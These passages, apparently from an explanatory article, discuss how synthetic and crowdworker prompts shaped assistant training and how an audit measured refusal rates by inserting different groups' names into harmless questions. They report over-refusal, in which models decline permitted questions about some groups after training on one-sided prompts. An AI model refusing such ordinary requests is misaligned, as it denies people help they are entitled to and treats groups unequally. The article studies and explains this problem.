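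Synthetic prompts imitate human ones, so they can carry over the effects of the older instructions that shaped those human prompts. In 2022, Bai and colleagues already trained their assistant on 369,000 prompts written by a model and 137,000 from the crowdworkers' data. They showed the model about ten good human prompts at a time and had it write more. The assistant learned about as efficiently from the model's prompts as from the human ones.

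Some developers now have an AI model judge answers against written principles. This could reduce the conflict between the two halves of Anthropic's data, because the judge would apply the same standard to a request for a recipe and a request for help with a robbery, instead of following opposite instructions. But a principle about avoiding harm could still lead to over-refusal if all the prompts about a group were hostile.

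The audit's refusal rates are therefore a poor estimate for today's leading models, which are far larger and train on different data. The problem is still relevant because the 2026 experiments reproduced over-refusal in newer open models by training them on one-sided prompts. Outsiders can test any public chatbot for over-refusal as the audit did, by inserting different groups' names into the same harmless questions. But without the training data, they can't tell whether a difference in refusal rates between groups comes from the topics, the answers or the rule for choosing between answers.
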